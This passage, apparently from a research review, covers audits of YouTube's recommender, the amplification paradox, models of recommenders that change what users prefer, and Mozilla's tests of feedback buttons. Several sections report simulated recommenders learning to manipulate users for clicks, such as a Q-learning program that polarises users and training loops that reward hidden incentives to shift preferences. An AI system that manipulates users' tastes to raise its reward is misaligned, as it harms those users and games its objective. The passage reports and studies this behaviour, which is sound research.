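If the control averages 0.15 and the bot that plays the first recommendation averages 0.06, the gap is 0.09. A positive gap means the person's own viewing was further right than what YouTube would have played. A negative gap would mean the recommender was leading them further right than they went themselves.

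The team ran this on 125 histories, usually two or three times each because YouTube's lists vary by chance. Thirty-two histories came from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers whose news viewing was largely far-right, a group that made up about 1% of all the histories. The researchers classified viewers by their first 60 videos alone, because selecting people for far-right viewing in the second half would have automatically made the control look extreme.

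All three kinds of recommendation were milder than the viewers' own choices. After allowing for what each person had watched before, the estimated gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the first video in the list and 0.016 for a random video from it. These differences are modest, since channel scores typically vary by about 0.08 around their average. The gap was larger for more partisan viewers, growing by 0.02 to 0.03 for every ten extra far-right videos they watched in the first half. In a 2023 preprint, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found only a small effect for centrists, less than a fifth of the usual spread in scores.

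The gap also stayed about the same from the first video after the split to the sixtieth, so the viewing of bots that followed recommendations did not become more extreme relative to that of the people they had copied. The result was similar for far-left viewers, and for the heaviest far-right viewers when the bots also subscribed to those viewers' three favourite channels.

The experiment also helps explain the bursts of far-right viewing in the earlier panel. After watching several far-right videos in a row, people went on to watch more far-right content than the rule-following bots did, by a wider margin than at other times. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst signals a change in the person's interests, and that YouTube was not overreacting to it.

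This comparison is better than the earlier audits could make because the histories are real and each bot has a matched control. However, the results for the heaviest far-right viewers rest on 17 histories. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, halving the time on each video and the pauses between videos, with limits of 10 minutes per video and 20 per pause. A fifth of the videos had no partisanship score, but filling in estimates for them did not change the conclusions. The team also found that recommendations tracked a viewer's history differently when a browser was logged out, whereas Chandio and colleagues had found that logging in made no measurable difference. If Hosseinmardi's team is right, audits with logged-out accounts, including Haroon's, may have missed part of how YouTube treats its regular users.

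### How quickly YouTube forgets

In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 or 120 videos and then switched to a centrist's history. This simulates someone who loses interest in the far right.

The recommendations beside the videos adjusted quickly. Within about 30 videos they looked like those of a centrist, and after 30 to 40 they no longer included far-right videos. It made no difference whether the bot had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage recommendations adjusted more slowly. They were moderate on average after about 30 videos, but a small share were still far-right after 90, and that share fell more slowly when the bot had watched 120 far-right videos rather than 30.

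According to a University of Pennsylvania article, the list beside a video depends more on what is playing at that moment. "Forgetting" therefore only partly describes what happened in that list, since the bots had switched to centrist videos. As in Srba's audit of conspiracy videos, the homepage is the better test of whether earlier viewing still affects recommendations.

### The amplification paradox

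By 2022 the audits and the panels appeared to contradict each other. Bots that blindly followed recommendations encountered more fringe content, but real viewers didn't seem to reach it through recommendations. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who had led the study of YouTube commenters, proposed an explanation with Veselovsky and West in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023). They built a simulated platform with 600 users and 600 videos: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right.

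Each video has a utility for each user, a fixed number that measures how much that user would get out of it. Centrist videos appeal to many people, and far-right videos appeal strongly to a few and hardly at all to the rest.

The recommender doesn't know them. It uses collaborative filtering, which means that it suggests what similar users have watched. For each user it finds the ten others whose histories overlap most with theirs and scores every unseen video:

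score = total similarity of those who watched the video / total similarity of all ten

A simplified example uses three similar users instead of ten, with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first and third have watched a video, its score is (0.5 + 0.2) / 1.0 = 0.7. The user then sees 20 recommendations and picks one.

How often users watch far-right videos depends on how they choose. Suppose 2 of the 20 videos are far-right, and a centrist user gets ten times as much utility from each of the other 18 as from either of those 2. If the user clicks at random, they will choose a far-right video 10% of the time, but if they choose in proportion to utility, they will do so 2 / (2 + 180) = 1.1% of the time.

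Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also needed a counterfactual, and used what the same user would choose from the whole catalogue without a recommender. For this centrist, far-right videos would make up 75 / (75 + 5,250) = 1.4% of those choices. If they make up more than 1.4% of what the user watches with the recommender, it has amplified them, while a share of 1.1% means it has slightly reduced them.

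In the first simulation, new users clicked at random, like the bots in an audit. The share of far-left and far-right recommendations increased wherever they started. For users who began with one far-right video, the far-right share rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. In the second simulation, users followed their preferences. Centrists rarely saw far-right or far-left videos and rarely chose them, and no group, on average, watched more of either than it would have chosen from the whole catalogue.

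A recommender can lead a user who blindly follows its recommendations toward fringe videos without leading real users there. This doesn't depend on the videos' politics, because far-right videos differ from the others in the model only in who likes them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the same could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry.

They call the model an "existence proof", meaning it shows one way both sets of findings could be true. They tried only one set of numbers and did not fit the model to YouTube. The findings may also have conflicted less than the word "paradox" suggests. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, even blindly following recommendations barely changed the average slant, and problematic channels remained a small share of recommendations.

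A larger limitation is that the model's users have fixed preferences, so it can't represent someone who watches a far-right video out of boredom and finds that they like it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest building models in which the recommender also shapes preferences.

### How much of it is demand?

Together, the panel and bot studies suggest that most people who watch far-right videos on YouTube do so because they want to. Four objections limit this conclusion.

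The most common objection is that both teams examined recommendations only after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. Chen's team recorded them in 2020, and Hosseinmardi's bots ran in early 2023. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that testing the older system would mean recreating it, which as far as they know is impossible. Their first panel covers the earlier years and showed no escalation within sessions, which counts against the strongest versions of Tufekci's charge, but it has no record of what YouTube recommended. The older system could also have affected the later results. If it had already led susceptible people to extremist channels and they had subscribed, they would appear in Chen's 2020 data as willing subscribers, and few susceptible people would remain for recommendations to lead there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations might even have increased some viewers'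 resentment before the 2018 survey measured it. None of this evidence describes YouTube after early 2023.

A second problem is that averages can hide bad outcomes for a small number of people. In Chen's study, 1% of participants, or about a dozen people, followed a recommendation to an extremist channel in a way that met all four conditions. YouTube has more than 250 million users in the United States, so the same rate there would mean about 2.5 million people in five months. Most of them presumably closed the video and forgot it, but neither a panel of 1,181 people nor an experiment that averages over 17 heavy viewers can show how many did not.

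The third objection is about what counts as a person's own preference, and I think none of the data resolves it. The control in the bot experiment replays what a real person watched while YouTube's recommendations were switched on. A viewer who likes far-right channels might, for example, see 30 recommendations beside a video, three of them from such channels, and click on one of the three.

The control bot plays the same video as the viewer, while the bot that picks at random plays one of the three only a tenth of the time. The experiment attributes this difference to the viewer's preference. But the viewer might have watched golf if YouTube had not recommended those three videos. The experiment therefore estimates what happens when a person stops choosing among YouTube's recommendations, rather than what happens without them.

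The same difficulty applies to the years before the experiment, because a viewer's first 60 videos, and the subscriptions in Chen's panel, may have started with a recommendation that nobody recorded. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, an experimental study of YouTube, notes that Chen's findings do not establish whether recommendations first introduced viewers to such channels.

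What people watch also depends on what creators make. Sarmad Chandio, who led the comparison of audit methods, and Rishab Nithyanand studied both in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and collected their YouTube histories for the months between. For two of five issues, such as abortion and immigration, each person said whether they would support a group that fought for their side even if it sometimes broke the law or resorted to violence.

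The researchers took the larger of each person's changes on the two issues and labelled 158 people "more extreme" because that change was well above average. After they removed everyone with fewer than 50 recorded videos, 52 of the 158 remained, along with 286 people whose views had stayed about the same. Some of the 52 may not really have changed, because even if people's answers fluctuate at random, the larger of two changes will tend to be positive, and a few will be large.

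Software counted words associated with anger, grievance and similar themes in the videos' titles and transcripts. The people who became more extreme watched videos with 6.8% more anger and 13% more grievance than the others did. But both measures fell over the year in the videos this group watched, so their viewing did not escalate. Anger rose in the videos watched by people whose views stayed the same.

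The differences between channels were larger. The 34 channels that the "more extreme" group watched with unusual intensity produced videos with 40% more anger than the 203 channels it watched less intensively than usual. However, 70% of the 34 were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC, Fox and Ben Shapiro's show, compared with 34% of the 203. The 203 also included entertainment such as The Kelly Clarkson Show, so much of the gap may be the difference between news and entertainment.

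Chandio and Nithyanand used Granger causality tests to find out whether creators or viewers changed first. These tests check whether past changes in one series, such as anger in new uploads, help predict another, such as anger in what people watch, better than the second series' own past does alone. In the "more extreme" group, anger, talk of power and references to outsiders all rose in uploads a few days before they rose in viewing. Anger in viewing also predicted anger in later uploads, which would happen if creators were responding to their audiences.

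Chandio and Nithyanand take this as evidence that supply mostly shapes demand, but their statistics are too weak to support that. They ran 24 such tests and reported the time lag that gave the strongest result in each. Six were significant, when chance alone would produce at least one. A news event such as the invasion of Ukraine could also affect uploads first and viewing later, without one causing the other. And because they had no record of recommendations, they couldn't tell whether the 52 people had looked for these channels or YouTube had suggested them.

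## Models and tests of recommenders that change what users prefer

The simulated users in Horta Ribeiro's model keep the same tastes however much they watch. The most serious accusation against recommenders is that they change real users' tastes. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that software rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software would be rewarded for making users extreme. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told the US Senate as an established fact that recommenders "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies".

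### How changing a user could pay

Suppose Gareth clicks on 50% of the home-brewing videos that YouTube recommends to him and 20% of the videos about the secret committee, but ten committee videos would change his tastes so that he clicked on 80% of any later ones. Over the next 100 recommendations, YouTube would get 50 clicks if it recommended only brewing videos and 10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.8 = 74 clicks if it recommended only committee videos.

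A short-sighted recommender, which predicts only the next click, compares 50% with 20% and shows a brewing video every time. A long-horizon recommender, which maximises total clicks, would choose the committee. Engineers can build one with reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns which bring the most reward over time. By 2022 YouTube and Meta had both published work on such recommenders. The software needs only data in which certain early recommendations are followed by more clicks, not a concept of persuasion.

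The result depends on the invented 80%. If the ten videos didn't change Gareth's tastes, the same plan would get 20 clicks. So the claim holds only if people's tastes change enough for the plan to increase total clicks, and the software finds the plan and uses it.

The evidence for both parts was thinner than the Senate statement implied. Russell and three co-authors wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". In 2023 Stray and colleagues found that researchers had demonstrated each link between recommendations, engagement and opinions in some setting, usually with small effects. The only study they knew of that covered the whole loop for a recommender was a simulation. Most of the work on Russell's claim therefore consists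 of models, which show what would happen if people's tastes responded to a feed in a particular way.

### Taste that follows the feed

One of the simplest models comes from Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*. They describe a user's taste, p, and an item, q, as lists of numbers, with one number for each attribute, such as brewing or politics. Both lists have length 1 when drawn as arrows. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the user's affinity for the item, written p·q, which runs from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). After the user watches the item,

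new p = p + η (p·q) q, rescaled to length 1

where η, the step size, sets how impressionable the user is. If the affinity is positive, the user's taste moves toward the item, and if it is negative, the taste moves away.

Suppose a user with taste (0.6, 0.8) is shown an item (1, 0), which is purely about the first topic, and the step size is 0.5. The affinity is 0.6, so the taste becomes (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 0.8). Dividing this by its length, 1.204, gives (0.75, 0.66). The affinity is now 0.75, and three more viewings of the same item raise it to 0.86, 0.93 and 0.97. A user who started at (−0.6, 0.8) would move to (−0.75, 0.66) after one viewing and would dislike the item more with each further viewing.

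Dean and Morgenstern point out that this makes it almost trivial to please users. The recommender finds any item that the user likes even slightly and shows it forever, and the user comes to love it. This strategy would get excellent star ratings, even though the user in the example has lost nearly all interest in the second topic. If tastes behave like this, satisfaction surveys such as YouTube's can't show whether a recommender served the tastes people had before they used it.

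They therefore gave the recommender a different goal, to keep users' tastes where they started. If those tastes are known and the catalogue is varied enough, the recommender can choose a mix of items whose combined pull hardly changes them. In the example, the item (1, 0) pulls the taste by (0.3, 0) and the item (0, 1) pulls it by (0, 0.4). Showing each half the time gives an average pull of (0.15, 0.2), which points in the same direction as the starting taste, (0.6, 0.8), so the taste hardly moves.

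The model leaves out boredom, although Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire of recommendations that are too alike, which would counteract the feedback. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, modelled another counteracting effect, in which users click less when they notice that their opinions have shifted a lot. In their equations, this reaction can prevent the shift that recommendations would otherwise cause.

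### Facebook's model of runaway preferences

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the recommender can know the user's taste. In practice, it has to learn that taste from feedback while the taste is changing. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues modelled the learning and the change in taste together. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook.

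Their recommender keeps a list of numbers, u, that describes the user, and gives each item x a score s = u·x. It converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). It then picks items at random, favouring those with high scores. The user likes high-scoring items a little more often than predicted and low-scoring items a little less often:

actual chance = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s)

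Here γ is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1. The function r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²) is largest for mild preferences and shrinks for firm ones. The factor α keeps the result between 0 and 1, and equals 1 − σ(s) for items with positive scores. Kalimeris and colleagues call r the "drift function", where drift means a change in the user's taste, not in the mix of items shown.

For an item with a score of 0.7 and a user with a sensitivity of 0.5, the predicted chance of a like is 67% and the actual chance is 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.33 × 1.0 = 83%. The recommender gets more likes than it predicted, raises its estimate and shows more such items. At a score of 3, r is below 0.001, so the extra liking almost disappears.

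Kalimeris and colleagues proved that a user's preferences strengthen at every step if the catalogue varies along every feature the recommender tracks and the recommender's description of the user starts with some preference. Preferences stay unchanged only while the user has none at all, and the slightest preference in any direction will grow. The proof sets no minimum for how common the favoured content must be.

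Growth at every step can still be slow if the steps are tiny, and Kalimeris and colleagues left the speed as an open question. Stray and colleagues expect real feedback loops to level off, because recommenders often enforce some variety, and people have limited time and also hear from friends and family.

In simulations with 100,000 invented items, of which 1% were "problematic", the recommender became increasingly likely to recommend a problematic item to users who leaned toward such content. This happened even when only 0.1% of items were problematic. The recommender first concentrated on ordinary items that resembled the user's starting taste, and these acted as a "bridge" to the problematic ones. That would be a mechanism for escalation among users drawn to problematic items from the start, but the simulation can't explain how someone indifferent to them becomes interested.

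The team also ran a three-week trial on Facebook's video recommender. They selected people who had been shown a lot of borderline nudity, meaning that it appeared in more than a quarter of the videos they were shown over a week. For 37,000 of these people, the recommender multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. For another 37,000, it left the scores unchanged. The first group saw progressively less borderline content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. So by 2021 at the latest, Facebook's recommender was showing some people so much of this material that it reduced their engagement. The trial doesn't test the model, though, because the team measured what people did, not whether their tastes had changed.

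### A test for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that it is harder than it seems to guarantee that a recommender is short-sighted. Short-sightedness appears to be an easy way to keep a recommender from changing what users prefer, since the benefits of changing them come only later. They call an incentive "hidden" when the software behaves as if it weren't there. To find out which changes to the training process would reveal a hidden incentive, they adapted the unit test, which in programming is a small check of a single property.

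In one of their two tests, a learning program repeatedly chooses to "defect" or "cooperate". Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

In a test by Krueger and colleagues, a program chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives it half a point more in the current round, whatever it did in the previous one. But a program that always defects gets −0.5 points per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating stands for changing the user, because it lowers the current reward and makes later rewards easier to get. Krueger and colleagues trained the program to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

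Programs passed the test with ordinary training. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the ordinary training. They used population-based training, which runs many programs side by side, periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, and then makes small random changes to the settings. A program that happened to cooperate had often received the benefit of cooperating by the time the outer loop compared scores, so the outer loop copied it. In large populations, programs often failed the test, although each one was still training only on its current reward. More frequent comparisons made failure more likely.

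Q-learning, a standard method, also failed in three of five runs without an outer loop, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, even though it too was set to value only the current reward. Because it usually repeats its last choice, it mostly receives 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. It therefore learns to rate cooperation as the better choice, even though it ignores future rewards.

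In the other test, a program must predict two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both if it ignores later rounds. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Here too, an outer loop led programs to guess badly in one round so they would score better later.

These results matter for companies because many choose between versions of a recommender by trial. If a company runs twenty short-sighted versions for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, it is selecting for anything that raised engagement over that month. That could include changes in the users, even if nobody designed a long-horizon system.

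Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping, which moves the programs between copies of the environment. When a program makes a sacrifice, the next program in that environment gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the program that made the sacrifice. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten programs and the shortest interval, programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

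It didn't work in their simulated news service, where seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to come back. With an outer loop, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. A recommender can also make its users more predictable without changing anyone's mind, by driving away the people it predicts badly. A platform that measured only the average tastes of its remaining users would mistake these departures for a change in preferences.

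### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formally defined Russell's worry. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he recognised friends in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Any model of recommendation therefore needs a hidden variable for what users care about. Recommendations can affect that variable.

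User tampering is "learnable" if a recommender can increase its reward by influencing the hidden variable. The recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect tastes. Researchers can test for exploitation by training the same software with and without this effect and comparing the results. They can do this only in a simulation, because they can't stop recommendations from influencing real people.

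Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users and three sources of political articles: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. A "strong left" user started out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on studies of political polarisation by Christopher Bail and colleagues, that showing people articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. A Q-learning program that took future clicks into account then made 30 recommendations to each user.

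For left-wing users, the program learned a three-phase strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify the user's political side. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to these now more receptive users. It did the reverse with right-wing users but did not use the strategy on the centrist user, because centrists could not be polarised in the simulation. The same phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

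The strategy gained few extra clicks. Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones loses about 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. Even if the chance of a left-wing click then rose to 75%, the last 15 recommendations would bring in only 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra clicks. A simple rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most-clicked source got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the program kept learning to polarise users when a mostly harmless alternative got nearly as many clicks. In this simulation at least, a company could also avoid tampering without losing many clicks.

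One proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a fixed model of the user's original tastes would predict, so that it gets no extra reward for changing those tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a user who became interested in politics independently would then keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes. To avoid this, the designer needs to know which changes would have happened without the recommender.

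### Forecasting a shift before launch

Carroll and colleagues tried to estimate, before launch, how a new recommender would change what users prefer. They wanted a company to be able to do this using only its existing records of what each user was shown and what they picked.

Preferences can't be observed directly, so the method has to infer them from choices, which requires an assumption about how people choose. Carroll and colleagues assume that a user picks an item with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). The value is x·u, the match between the item x and the user's current preferences u, and β measures how consistently the user picks what they value most. If β is 1, a brewing video is worth 1 to a user and a football video is worth 0, the user picks brewing e / (e + 1) = 73% of the time. Conversely, with the same β, the formula implies that someone who picks brewing 73% of the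 time values it one unit more than football.

A neural network estimates a user's preferences at the next step from their history. Training adjusts these estimates until, combined with the assumed rule, they predict the choices users made. In the process, the network learns how preferences tend to change after different recommendations.

The company can then simulate the new recommender. The network estimates a user's current preferences, the new recommender supplies a list of items, and the software picks one according to the rule. The software adds this simulated choice to the user's history and repeats the process. Each run produces one possible future for that user, and many runs give a forecast.

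The forecast still doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define harmful changes. They name some "safe shifts" that they think are unlikely to cause much trouble, and flag anything far from them. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning how the user's preferences would change if a recommender picked items at random. They measure the departure from a safe shift as

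D = Σ E[x·u(recommender) − x·u(safe)]

where x is an item that the user picks under the new recommender, u(recommender) is the user's preferences by then, and u(safe) is what the preferences would have been on the safe path. E averages over possible futures, and Σ adds up the time steps.

Suppose a new recommender leads a viewer to watch three videos that are purely about politics, so that the value of each is simply the viewer's taste for politics at that moment:

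| Video | Taste under the new recommender | Taste on the safe path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

D is 0.6. The platform would record engagement of 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.6, but the same three videos would be worth only 1.0 to the person this viewer would otherwise have become.

D can be negative, unlike the distance between two videos, when the items suit the safe preferences better than the current ones. It also counts only what the viewer watches, so D would still be 0.6 if the recommender had destroyed this viewer's interest in brewing and never showed another brewing video.

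### Engagement up, score down

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They generated 10,000 ten-step histories. Each user's preferences were a point on a circle, and all users started close together. At two points elsewhere on the circle, users chose more consistently, so a recommender that moved them there could get more engagement. Russell's premise that predictable users are more profitable was therefore built into the simulation.

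They trained a short-sighted recommender and a long-horizon one to maximise engagement. They then trained penalised versions of both to maximise the equally weighted sum of engagement, the value of the chosen items under the user's initial preferences, and the value of those items under the user's natural preferences. The last row of the table is engagement minus the value under natural preferences.

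| | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Summed score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| D from natural preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its summed score was 35% lower. It moved users to one part of the circle, where they were satisfied with items that, on balance, they would have disliked if they had been given a random feed instead. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

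Penalised training raised the long-horizon recommender's score to 16.05 and cut its engagement to 5.28, which is 30% below the unpenalised version but only 8% below the ordinary short-sighted recommender. The high score alone proves little, because this recommender was trained to maximise it. The fall in D and the modest loss of engagement compared with the short-sighted recommender are more informative.

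These figures come from recommenders that Carroll and colleagues trained and scored with full knowledge of the users' true preferences. A real company would have only the neural network's estimates. When the team trained the penalised recommender on simulated choices from the network, it still achieved a true score of 15.52, while an unpenalised one trained the same way scored 3.36.

The network was less reliable as a warning system. It ranked the long-horizon recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's engagement at 5.58 and its value under natural preferences at 2.05. Those estimates imply a D of about 3.5, when the true figure was 8.58, so a company relying on the network would have underestimated the shift by more than half.

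### What real users might do differently

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and that this may not happen in real settings. Their simulated users also changed in a simple way, by adopting preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. Real preferences depend on beliefs about much more than what the feed will offer next, so the network might need far more data, and more varied data, to predict them.

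Another weakness is the method's assumed rule for how people choose. If people watch videos they dislike, the method will protect preferences they don't have. The estimates remained fairly accurate when the team deliberately gave the network a wrong rule. The wrong rule also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a company could check against its own records. But the team tested only one wrong rule, in a simulation, and a rule can predict clicks well even if it is wrong about what they mean.

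Simulated users have since become more elaborate. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 users simulated by language models browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror. As they scrolled, and especially after 20 pages, they rated action and horror films higher and generally rated very different films lower. This matches the known tendency of people to like what they see often. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave and could be reproducing the effect from that text, so the result is weak evidence about real viewers.

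### Whether "natural" preferences exist

A random recommender is an odd baseline for how preferences develop naturally. Carroll and colleagues wanted to know how preferences would develop in someone who could see everything on offer and choose freely, but no such person exists, so they used random lists instead. A random feed still depends on what creators upload, and it can also change people's preferences. Hązła and colleagues, who first proposed the rule that Dean and Morgenstern use, showed that under that rule, a population in which everyone sees the same randomly chosen items almost surely splits into two opposing camps.

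People may not have settled preferences for a recommender to change in the first place. Carroll and colleagues cite psychological work suggesting that actions create preferences as well as revealing them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, offers a different explanation for unstable tastes, which is that a person may have fixed preferences but still be finding out what they are. If their experiences are too similar, they can learn the wrong lesson or nothing at all. For example, someone who has only watched brewing videos by one very funny presenter can't tell whether they like brewing or the presenter. Their ratings will shift as they watch more widely, even though their tastes haven't changed.

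The same difficulty arises with real data. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, separates the influence of recommendations from viewers' underlying preferences to simulate what people would watch if the catalogue were different. The study discusses a problem economists have worked on since the 1980s, which is how to tell whether someone keeps choosing the same kind of thing because earlier choices led to later ones or because they liked it all along.

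Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report a field experiment on a large short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to sleep, for a randomly assigned group of users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. The increase in use lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

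Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. In their account, the campaign made it show them more, the users responded, and it kept recommending related videos. The result is good evidence that a temporary change in a feed can retrain a recommender and have lasting effects on what people watch. It is weaker evidence that these users already liked celebrity content, because a week of celebrity videos could also have created the taste and produced the same clicks. Surveys of both groups before and after the campaign could have helped separate the two explanations.

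## Whether users can make a recommender stop showing what they do not want

Recommenders learn mostly from revealed preferences, which are what people's choices appear to show, rather than from stated preferences, which are what people say when asked. Lingering on a video out of horror or boredom can therefore count as liking it. If someone spends four evenings watching a channel he thinks is rubbish, a recommender that counts watch time will treat this as a strong interest and offer him more.

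Researchers can look for such mistakes by asking people about the items in their feeds. They can also send the platform a refusal, such as a click on "Not interested", and measure how much of the refused content remains. This requires a comparison group, because feeds also change without a refusal. For example, if a refused topic falls from 6% to 2% of a user's recommendations in the month after the click, but only from 6% to 5% for similar users who sent no refusal, the click removed three of the five percentage points that would otherwise have remained, or 60%.

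### Videos that viewers regretted

For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report any video they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people took part, and 1,662 of them reported 3,362 videos.

YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, and Mozilla concluded that "the algorithm is the problem". That figure alone proves little, because YouTube had said that recommendations drive at least 70% of all watch time. It is more informative to compare rates. Volunteers regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations, about 45% more than the 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Some gap is to be expected, because people who search already have an idea of what they want.

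Research assistants checked about a third of the reports against YouTube's own rules and judged that 12.2% of the videos should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended. Most of the regretted videos were therefore unwanted but broke no rule. When Mozilla knew what a volunteer had watched beforehand, 43.3% of the regretted recommendations were unrelated to it, so they don't fit either meaning of "rabbit hole". For example, one volunteer was watching an Art Garfunkel music video and was then recommended a video about a biased debate moderator.

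People who install a tool for reporting regrets are not typical viewers, and Mozilla acknowledges that they may have had different ideas of what to report. The study also can't show whether they could have avoided these videos by telling YouTube what they didn't want.

### Four buttons and a placebo

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) tested YouTube's controls in a randomised experiment. A new version of Mozilla's extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. Depending on the participant's group, pressing it sent YouTube a dislike, "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or removed the video from their watch history. In the control group the button did nothing. The experiment needed this comparison because people who reject a video may also change what they watch, which could change their recommendations even if the controls had no effect.

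Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 people who took part between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 of whom rejected at least one video. The extension recorded nearly 568 million recommendations. The researchers paired each rejected video with videos YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards. Research assistants then compared the videos in about 44,000 pairs and counted a recommendation as "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video.

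YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" option prevented 43% of bad recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. Disliking a video prevented 12%, and selecting "Not interested" prevented 11%. One participant removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their history. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with similar titles, and eventually recommended the same video again.

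Mozilla's detailed write-up of the results, *Meager and inadequate*, estimates that bad recommendations made up only about 2.3% of the pairs in the control group, or 23 in every 1,000. If the percentages above apply to all pairs, "Don't recommend channel" would reduce the 23 to about 13, and "Not interested" would reduce it to about 20.

The random assignment and the placebo make this good evidence that one click usually does little. It is weaker evidence that YouTube ignores what users want, because a click doesn't show what the user disliked about the video. One participant rejected a Fox News clip in which Tucker Carlson attacked Justin Trudeau, and YouTube later recommended a Carlson clip about transgender people. That counts as a failure if the participant was tired of Carlson, but not if they were tired of Canadian politics. Mozilla concedes that a single click perhaps shouldn't suppress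 a whole topic, and that what people watched afterwards may have justified some of the recommendations.

"Don't recommend channel" is less ambiguous, but it didn't always work either. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. In the group whose button sent this request, about 0.1% did, though the share should have been close to zero.

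### Forty refusals in a row

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, reports a more controlled test from August 2022. The researchers used 140 test accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic: the Alt-right, opposition to religion, the American political left or the American political right. This raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each account then repeated one action 40 times, such as clicking "Not interested" on a recommended video from the topic, deleting a video from its history or watching neutral news.

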